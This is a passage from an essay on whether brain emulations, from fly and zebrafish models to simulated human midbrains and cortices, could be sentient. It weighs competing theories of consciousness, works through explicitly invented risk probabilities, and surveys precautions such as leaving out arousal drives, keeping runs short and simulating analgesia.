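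Birch sees a general dilemma here. We have good evidence that a healthy human brain is enough for consciousness, because people can report what they experience, but that evidence doesn't extend to flies, whose brains are very different. A theory with fewer requirements covers more animals, but it has to rely more on evidence from subjects who cannot report anything.

Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021), in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, argue against the comparison between the midbrain and the central complex. They note that destroying the superior colliculus has only modest effects on sight in rodents and primates, while damage to the visual cortex blinds people. This is a good argument against the view that the colliculus is *necessary* for visual experience. But Barron and Klein need only the weaker claim that midbrain structures are *sufficient* for some experience, which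 can't be tested in an animal that still has its cortex.

The new map of the fly's brain and nerve cord raises a different difficulty for Barron and Klein, because it suggests that flies control much of their behavior through local loops, in which sensory neurons mainly affect muscles and organs in the same part of the body. That looks less like control by a single center. But the map also shows that brain regions for navigation and learning supervise these loops, so Barron and Klein can reply that a brain can control the body centrally without controlling every movement.

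Even if Barron and Klein are right that insects have some kind of subjective experience, insects might not suffer. Paul and Mendl ask whether any of that experience feels good or bad. An insect's needs might only make important things look larger or brighter in its picture of the world. Alternatively, pleasure and displeasure might have evolved first, as a way to compare very different options such as eating and hiding. The philosopher Andy Lamey asks whether a creature that was conscious but could not feel pain would have any moral standing. An emulated central complex could raise the same question, because a working compass and map might give a model a point of view without giving it anything to care about.

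### The larval zebrafish

A larval zebrafish is only about 4 millimeters long, but its brain is much more like ours than a fly's is. Its optic tectum is the counterpart of our superior colliculus. The fish also has a hypothalamus, and brainstem cell groups that release noradrenaline and serotonin. These structures and ours come from the same ancestral vertebrate brain, so a supporter of the subcortical view doesn't need an analogy as bold as Barron and Klein's to worry about a faithful copy of the fish's brain.

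Fish also have a pallium, the part of the forebrain that gives rise to the cortex in mammals. Someone who holds R3 could accept that fish feel but attribute their feeling to the pallium. An emulation of the whole fish could then be sentient on both views, but an emulation of its midbrain alone could be sentient on only one.

Some evidence suggests that the forebrain matters in animals without a cortex. Key and colleagues recount that the 19th-century physiologist Friedrich Goltz removed the forebrains of frogs. The frogs sat still for long periods and ignored prey even when starving, so he had to force-feed them. They could have lost the drive to act, the feeling of hunger or both, but their midbrains were not enough to keep them pursuing food.

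Fish models are less developed than fly models. Zanichelli and colleagues found that fish models generally do not cover the whole brain or follow its measured wiring. The most detailed recent one is simZFish, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes simZFish's virtual body, which has cameras for eyes, a pair of fins, and a chain of segments with motors at the joints.

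The model reproduces the optomotor response, a reflex in which a fish turns and swims along with a moving scene. In a stream, this keeps the current from carrying the fish away. Researchers show the virtual fish drifting stripes, as they do with living larvae, and its circuits turn the motion it sees into swimming. *The embodied brain* (2026) reports that Liu and colleagues changed the controller and body in ways that would be impossible in a living fish, and built a robot to check their conclusions.

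Other researchers use simZFish to generate artificial recordings. Because they know which circuits produced the activity, they can check whether a method for inferring a brain's mechanisms from recordings gives the right answer. This check is useful before applying the method to a living fish, whose mechanisms aren't known in advance.

The optomotor response is an unlikely source of suffering, because a fish can hold its position without being hungry or afraid. The published descriptions of simZFish cover the circuits for this reflex, not a hypothalamus that tracks the body's needs. simZFish contains far less of its animal's nervous system than Shiu's silent fly brain does, though its eyes and body may make it look more like an animal.

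That could change faster for fish than for mice. Researchers can already record from nearly all of a live larval zebrafish's brain at once. If they combine such recordings with a corrected connectome from the same animal, they could fit a model to the activity of the tectum, hypothalamus and arousal system together. On the subcortical view, that would be the first emulation to include most of the structures that matter.

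### The New York Declaration and its critics

In 2024, a group of scientists and philosophers said in the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness that there is at least a realistic possibility of consciousness in all vertebrates, including fish, and in many invertebrates, "including, at minimum, cephalopod molluscs, decapod crustaceans and insects" (quoted in *Phenomenal interface theory*). The Cambridge Declaration of 2012 named all mammals and birds but was more tentative about other animals.

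Brian Key argued in 2016 that fish do not feel pain because their brains lack the necessary circuits. Birch counts 46 published commentaries on the article. In 2021, Key and colleagues extended the argument to fruit flies. They argue that a brain feels a stimulus only if it is aware of its own processing of that stimulus, which requires layers of circuits that predict the result of the processing. They looked for these layers in what was then known of the fly's pain-related wiring and did not find them.

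Key and colleagues conclude in their summary that fruit flies "cannot feel pain," but in the article itself they write that they are not trying to prove this categorically, and that both their theory and the available map of the fly's brain may be incomplete. Read that way, they and the declaration's signatories differ mainly over the burden of proof. Key and colleagues want sufficient evidence before anyone attributes feeling to insects, while the signatories ask only whether feeling is realistically possible. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, review evidence on insects' emotions, attention and sleep and still conclude that there is "no formal certainty."

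The declaration's question is the better one for deciding how to treat a living fly or fish, because wrongly denying that these animals can suffer could allow a great deal of suffering. But the declaration's evidence comes mostly from the behavior of living animals, so it doesn't automatically apply to a model that reproduces a few of their reflexes. Key's theory at least gives researchers something to look for inside a model. He and his colleagues wrote before the 2024 connectome was available, and anyone can now search it for the layered circuits they thought were missing.

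## Choosing between a simulated midbrain and a simulated cortex

A laboratory that could afford only one large simulation might have to choose between a model of the upper brainstem and a model of the cortex. Which model poses the greater welfare risk depends on how likely each view is and on what the engineers build into each model.

### Size and cost

Fewer than 1 billion of the human brain's neurons lie outside the cortex and cerebellum. The main subcortical structures have about 700 million, less than a twentieth of the cortex's 16 billion.

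A model with fewer neurons needs less hardware. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations on large computer clusters have approached the scale of a human brain, though with simplified neurons. The main limits are now memory and the speed at which processors exchange data. As a rough illustration, if every neuron had 5,000 synapses and the program stored four bytes for each, the cortex would take up 320 terabytes and the 700 million neurons below it would take up 14.

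The saving could be smaller in practice. If the subcortical theories are right about what feeling involves, a midbrain model may need neuromodulators and other details that a cortex model can do without. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, explain that extra detail requires more measurements and more computation, and that modelers have no established rule for how finely to divide each simulated neuron.

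The difference in size is also much smaller in mice. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2006) counted about 14 million neurons in the mouse's cortex, 42 million in its cerebellum and 15 million elsewhere. Researchers will probably emulate parts of a mouse before parts of a person, so the first laboratory to face this choice might not need much less computing power to model everything below the cortex than to model the cortex itself. A model of the midbrain alone would still need less computing power than a model of the cortex.

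Birch warns against taking comfort from a low neuron count, because bees are sentience candidates with only about a million neurons, and researchers already hope to grow organoids with around 10 million.

### Birch's brainstem rule

Birch proposes a "brainstem rule" for organoids. If an organoid grows or connects itself to a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles, researchers should treat the organoid as a sentience candidate, whatever its size. An artificial system that did the work of a brainstem would also count as one.

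The rule draws on the view, accepted by both sides, that a person whose brainstem has permanently stopped working is not sentient, which is why doctors may take organs from registered donors who are brain-dead. Theorists on both sides therefore have a reason to think an organoid feels nothing as long as it has nothing like a brainstem. Once it has one, that reason no longer applies, and the organoid would probably be sentient on the theories of Merker, Panksepp and Solms. Birch offers the rule only as a sufficient ground for caution, so it doesn't imply that an organoid with a brainstem is sentient or that every organoid without one is safe.

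Birch doesn't think skepticism about whether a piece of tissue could be sentient should outweigh the presence of a brainstem. He shares that skepticism as a starting point, since neuroscientists have experimented on small samples of cortex for years without anyone suggesting that the samples might suffer. But if someone could remove a person's body and leave the brainstem fully working, we would have no right to be confident that the person had stopped feeling. An organoid with a working brainstem would be a similar system that researchers had built from cells.

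Current organoids consist mostly of cortical neurons, so they give cortex-centered theorists more reason for concern than they give Merker. Trujillo and colleagues (2019) grew cortical organoids for ten months and recorded bursts of synchronized activity that became stronger and more frequent. A statistical model they had trained to estimate the age of premature babies from EEGs also estimated the age of organoids older than 25 weeks better than chance. The model was designed to find similarities, so its success doesn't mean that the organoids' activity was equivalent to a baby's. The recordings do show that cortical tissue can develop organized activity without arousal from a brainstem.

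Birch's clause about artificial brainstems matters most for simulations. An arousal drive that put an emulated cortex through cycles of sleep and waking would seem to satisfy it, but a constant drive might not, because it would produce no cycles. If it didn't, that would be a poor reason to worry less about the emulation, because a person kept permanently awake would still be conscious.

The reason for concern also differs between the two models. The subcortical view raises concern about the midbrain model, while on the cortex-centered view, a simple arousal drive might be all that the simulated cortex was missing. The drive contains no superior colliculus or PAG, so theories like Merker's give no reason to think that the drive itself could feel. Under the brainstem rule, both models deserve precautions once they have working arousal, but the rule doesn't establish which one is riskier.

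### A worked comparison with invented numbers

The numbers in this comparison are invented. They show which questions affect the ranking and are not estimates of the real risks.

Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.2 to the subcortical view, 0.7 to the cortex-centered view, and 0.1 to other possibilities, such as Penfield and Jasper's hypothesis, on which neither the midbrain nor the cortex would feel anything alone. Suppose also that a simulation can feel if it has the right organization.

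If the subcortical view is correct, the midbrain model has a 0.5 probability of meeting the conditions for feeling. For example, it might fail because it lacks signals from a body, or because a midbrain cut from an adult's scan has abruptly lost its cortical input. Since the subcortical view has a 0.2 probability of being correct, the chance that the model feels something is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

If the cortex-centered view is correct, the cortex model has a 0.02 probability of being conscious without an arousal drive and a 0.3 probability with one. Even a conscious cortex might see colors or hear tones without minding them, so we assume a 0.3 probability that its experience has valence.

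| What the comparison includes | Risk from the cortex model | Risk from the midbrain model | Greater risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arousal drive | 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014 | 0.10 | Midbrain |
| An arousal drive | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 0.10 | Cortex |
| An arousal drive, counting only experience with valence | 0.21 × 0.3 = 0.063 | 0.10 | Midbrain |

Without an arousal drive, the cortex model is less likely to be conscious than the midbrain model. Adding the drive makes the cortex model 15 times as likely to be conscious as before, and more likely than the midbrain model. Engineers might add it just to make the cortex behave more realistically, without realizing how much it affects the risk. Even with the drive, though, the cortex model is less likely than the midbrain model to have experiences that feel good or bad.

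Applying the valence discount only to the cortex makes sense on Panksepp's and Solms's theories, in which subcortical structures produce feelings such as fear and hunger. But Merker's theory gives the midbrain a broader role, so an emulated midbrain might be aware of where things are without caring about any of them. If the probability that the midbrain's experience has valence is below 0.63, the cortex model becomes the greater risk again.

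We can also calculate how much credence in the subcortical view would make the two risks equal. Let *s* be this credence. If we keep 0.1 for other possibilities, the credence in the cortex-centered view is 0.9 − *s*. Let *k* be the probability that the cortex model has the kind of experience we are counting, assuming the cortex-centered view is correct. The risks are equal when

0.5 × *s* = *k* × (0.9 − *s*), which gives *s* = 0.9*k* / (0.5 + *k*).

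Without an arousal drive, *k* is 0.02 and the break-even credence is about 0.03. With a drive, *k* is 0.3 and the break-even credence rises to about 0.34. When only experience with valence counts, *k* is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and the break-even credence is about 0.14. In this last case, someone who gives the subcortical view a 10% chance should worry more about the cortex model, and someone who gives it a 20% chance should worry more about the midbrain model, a difference in credence that could easily arise between well-informed people.

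Doubt about whether any simulation can feel would reduce both risks by the same factor, so it would not change which is greater. The Damasios' claim about chemical signaling is an exception because it would mainly reduce the risk from a midbrain model that left such signaling out.

Joining the midbrain and cortex models would create a larger risk than running either one alone. The two views cannot both be right, so we can add their contributions to the risk, which gives at least 0.10 + 0.063 = 0.163. Any chance that Penfield and Jasper are right would raise the total, because the combined model would also meet their conditions. A laboratory could build the combined model gradually, by making the arousal drive more realistic until it amounted to a model of the brainstem.

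Birch thinks that nobody can put precise, agreed probabilities on whether an organoid is sentient, and that ethics committees should weigh such risks in broad terms. The same is true of simulations. Still, even with large changes to the numbers in the example, a cortex without an arousal drive is a smaller risk than a working midbrain, unless the subcortical view is very unlikely. A modest change in credence can reverse the other two rankings.

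### Intensity, running time and copies

A small chance of terrible suffering can matter more than a larger chance of mild discomfort. To compare the suffering that two projects might cause, we can multiply four quantities:

expected suffering = chance of suffering × intensity × simulated time × number of copies.

The difference in size matters most for how many copies a computer can run. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* notes that people can copy software exactly and quickly if they have the hardware. If computing needs depend only on neuron counts, a computer that could run one human cortex could run about 23 models of the structures below it. With the chances from the example, the cortex would have to suffer about 36 times as intensely as each model to match the expected suffering of all 23. A computer that could run one mouse cortex could run only about one model of the structures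 below it, and the cortex would have to suffer about 1.6 times as intensely to match that model's expected suffering.

The calculation treats each copy as a separate sufferer. Philosophers disagree about whether two runs of exactly the same computation contain two experiences or one. The disagreement would hardly matter in most experiments, because researchers would give the copies different inputs to see how they responded.

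Nobody knows how to compare the intensity of suffering in a simulated midbrain with that in a simulated cortex. A cortex could make suffering worse by adding memories of past pain and dread of more. It could also make suffering easier to bear, since a person can understand that an injection will soon be over. Feinstein's patient sometimes reacted unusually strongly to pain after losing several cortical areas, which gives some reason to think that the cortex can restrain pain.

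Running time should be measured inside the simulation. Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* reports that software brains might run a million times faster than ours. Even at a thousand times normal speed, one minute of computing would simulate almost 17 hours of life. At a thousandth of normal speed, an hour of computing would simulate less than four seconds.

### How a European panel handled unborn animals

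The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has already had to give practical advice without knowing whether feeling requires a cortex. Germany, Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands asked it whether unborn farm animals can suffer when their mothers are slaughtered. Their request cited researchers who think a fetus is never awake and lacks the necessary cortical activity, but also Merker's claim that conscious perception takes place in the brainstem.

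*Animal welfare aspects in respect of the slaughter or killing* (More, Bicout and colleagues, 2017) reports that about 3% of dairy cows slaughtered in Europe were in the last third of pregnancy. The panel judged it 90–100% likely that fetuses at this stage have the structures needed for pain or discomfort, but 66–99% likely that the state of their brains prevents conscious perception based in the cortex. Fetal brains receive little oxygen, show mostly sleep-like EEGs, and contain adenosine, a chemical that keeps their activity low.

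The panel found no direct evidence of subcortical awareness in these animals. It estimated a 1–33% likelihood that the state of the fetal brain would permit such awareness if it existed. This estimate corresponds to the second step in the worked comparison, where the midbrain model received a probability of 0.5. The panel didn't estimate how likely subcortical awareness was in general, but multiplying its range by the invented credence of 0.2 in the subcortical view gives a risk between 0.2% and about 7%.

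Separating the two steps helps because people who disagree about consciousness can still agree on the second. For example, a committee reviewing an emulated midbrain could ask neuroscientists whether the model meets Merker's conditions, even if most of those neuroscientists reject his theory.

The panel also wrote partly conflicting procedures for the two assumptions about fetal feeling. If fetuses can't feel, slaughterhouse workers should leave the fetus undisturbed in the womb for 30 minutes after its mother dies, by which time it will also be dead. If fetuses might feel and the mother is already dead, workers should remove the fetus at once, then stun and kill it. If they discover the pregnancy when the animal arrives, they should kill mother and fetus together with an overdose of anesthetic. Waiting 15 minutes as a compromise would satisfy neither assumption. A laboratory could similarly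 prepare different precautions for the subcortical and cortex-centered views before running a model.

The panel's likelihoods do not apply to an emulation of a fetal brain. The panel was confident that fetuses are unaware largely because of adenosine and low oxygen. If modelers copied the wiring but left out these influences, much of the reason for thinking the fetus was unaware would not carry over to the emulation.

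### Sandberg's principle of assuming the most

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with living ones. His principle of assuming the most says that researchers should assume an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. BioEdge takes this to mean that software brains deserve the same respect as laboratory animals.

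Sandberg gives the example of a scientist who reaches into a virtual cage and pinches a simulated rat's tail. Doing this to a living rat would raise serious objections under animal research rules, so his principle counts against doing it to the emulation. But evidence can override the assumption. He told Ars Technica that if a model's electrical activity looked nothing like the animal's, this would suggest the simulation was not close at all. Activity resembling an epileptic seizure might also mean the model was unconscious, though he found that case more worrying.

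A critic could object that the principle would block harmless work. Neuroscientists run many small models of cortical circuits, and reviewing each one for possible suffering would waste a lot of time. Such reviews might also drive researchers back to experiments on living animals. Birch similarly worries that excessive caution about organoids could undermine their promise as replacements for animals.

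*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) describes proposals ranging from Thomas Metzinger's outright ban on artificial consciousness research to milder safeguards. Chomanski thinks outlawing emulations would lose their potential benefits and could create a black market run by unscrupulous people.

The objection is stronger against a ban than against Sandberg's principle that researchers should treat a model like the animal it copies. Ethical rules place few restrictions on experiments with invertebrates, so treating an emulated fly like a fly would block very little research. It would also be easy to justify exempting the current fly model, because it is silent without input. Sandberg told Ars Technica that he wasn't worried about any simulation that existed at the time.

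For mammals, the principle could be more demanding, but existing law might not enforce it. Chomanski considers extending the US Animal Welfare Act to emulations and notes that the Act excludes rats and mice, the species laboratories use most. An emulated mouse could therefore be a sentience candidate and still receive no protection under the Act.

Emulations of part of a brain are harder to treat by analogy with the original. The original of an emulated midbrain is only part of a mouse, and people disagree about what that part could feel on its own. If researchers assume the most that any serious theory allows, they will have to protect both the midbrain and a cortex with an arousal drive, and Sandberg's principle won't help them choose between the two. It would be sensible to use Birch's brainstem rule to decide which models need review, and then Sandberg's principle to decide how to treat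 them. Reviewers could still add a model without an arousal drive if its activity looked like that of a waking brain.

### Design choices that might reduce the risk

A laboratory can reduce the risk by changing what it builds or how it runs the model. It has five options, which limit the research in different ways, and some reduce the risk only if a particular one of the two views is correct.

| Choice | View on which it reduces the risk | What the research loses |
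|---|---|---|
| Model the cortex first | Subcortical | Early work on sleep, fear and bodily needs |
| Leave out the arousal drive | Cortex-centered | Realistic activity of a waking cortex |
| Leave out the PAG | Subcortical, especially Solms's version | Complete models of defense, vocalization and pain control |
| Keep runs short | Both | Slow learning, lasting moods and sleep cycles |
| Simulate analgesia | Both, if it acts in the right places | The study of ordinary pain and of learning from it |

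Modeling the cortex first is close to current practice, since the largest dense maps of mammalian brain tissue come from the cortex. The model could still suffer if the cortex-centered view of consciousness is right and someone adds an arousal drive. A small piece of sensory cortex would be a safer start than the whole cortex, because workspace and higher-order theories hold that consciousness requires several areas working together. The rear part of the insula would be a riskier start, because stimulating it sometimes causes pain.

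Leaving out the arousal drive makes the largest difference in the worked comparison. The chance that the cortex has an experience with valence falls from 0.063 to 0.0042. Simulating a small piece of sensory cortex without the arousal drive carries a low risk on both views and is probably the best place for a cautious laboratory to begin.

Modelers risk including an arousal drive without calling it one. They often feed random background input into a simulated cortex to keep its neurons firing, and that input might do some of what the brainstem normally does. They might also adjust each neuron's excitability to match recordings from awake mice, which would build the effects of arousal into the model's settings.

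Modelers could check for hidden arousal by simulating the magnetic-pulse test that researchers use on patients. If a supposedly unaroused model responded with the complex, spreading activity of an awake brain, its builders should treat it as if it had an arousal drive.

**Leaving out the PAG** looks like a weak safeguard given the lesion experiments in cats and rats, because a model without one might still feel distress but be unable to show it. The PAG also contains a pathway that suppresses pain, so removing it might increase pain in a model that kept the pain signals from the spinal cord. On the cortex-centered view, leaving it out would not directly protect a cortex with an arousal drive.

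Keeping simulation runs short reduces the amount of suffering without requiring anyone to decide where in the brain it arises. But a run would have to be very short to prevent suffering entirely, since Bejjani's patient showed profound sadness within five seconds of midbrain stimulation. Short runs also add up to long exposure if repeated, and a thousand one-minute runs contain almost 17 hours of simulated time.

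Restarting a model from a backup could also repeat its pain. Sandberg said in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that emulations could be stopped, deleted and restored from backups. If researchers saved a model in the middle of a painful experiment, every run started from that backup would begin in pain. They could avoid this by saving a calm state and checking it before making copies.

Sandberg suggests **simulating analgesia**. He told Ars Technica that virtual painkillers could work far better than real ones: "You literally leave out the signals that would correspond to pain." In a model of a whole animal, researchers might do this by blocking the simulated nerves that carry injury signals. A fragment may have no such nerves, and pain might arise from activity inside the model, as phantom pain does in people. Blocking only the cortical areas that locate and identify pain would not be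 enough either, because Ploner's patient had lost the use of such areas on one side and still felt something unpleasant.

A virtual opioid would do little in a model that lacked the PAG's pain-suppressing pathway or the receptors that trigger it. Linssen and Koene warn that leaving out some biological processes could affect behavior in ways that are very hard to detect without specific tests. A modeler might therefore remove a mechanism that limits pain and notice no difference in an experiment about vision.

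Pain is also only one kind of suffering. If the theories of Panksepp and Solms are right, a model without pain signals could still feel afraid, breathless or desperately hungry. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a fictional company, OpenMind, and its human emulation, Emma. The company could monitor Emma and prevent brain states that correspond to human pain, but during training she would often be in states that no ordinary human brain enters, and neuroscientists might not know what those felt like. The company would also have more incentive to stop Emma from *appearing* to suffer than to stop her from suffering.

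If a laboratory judged a virtual painkiller by whether a simulated midbrain stopped crying out or trying to escape, a painkiller that only weakened the outputs controlling those actions would appear to work. Researchers would need to check whether it also reduced the activity that drives those outputs, and whether a model that could learn still worked to avoid the stimulus when escape required a new action. Even then, they would know only that the painkiller had removed the signs of pain they had tested for.
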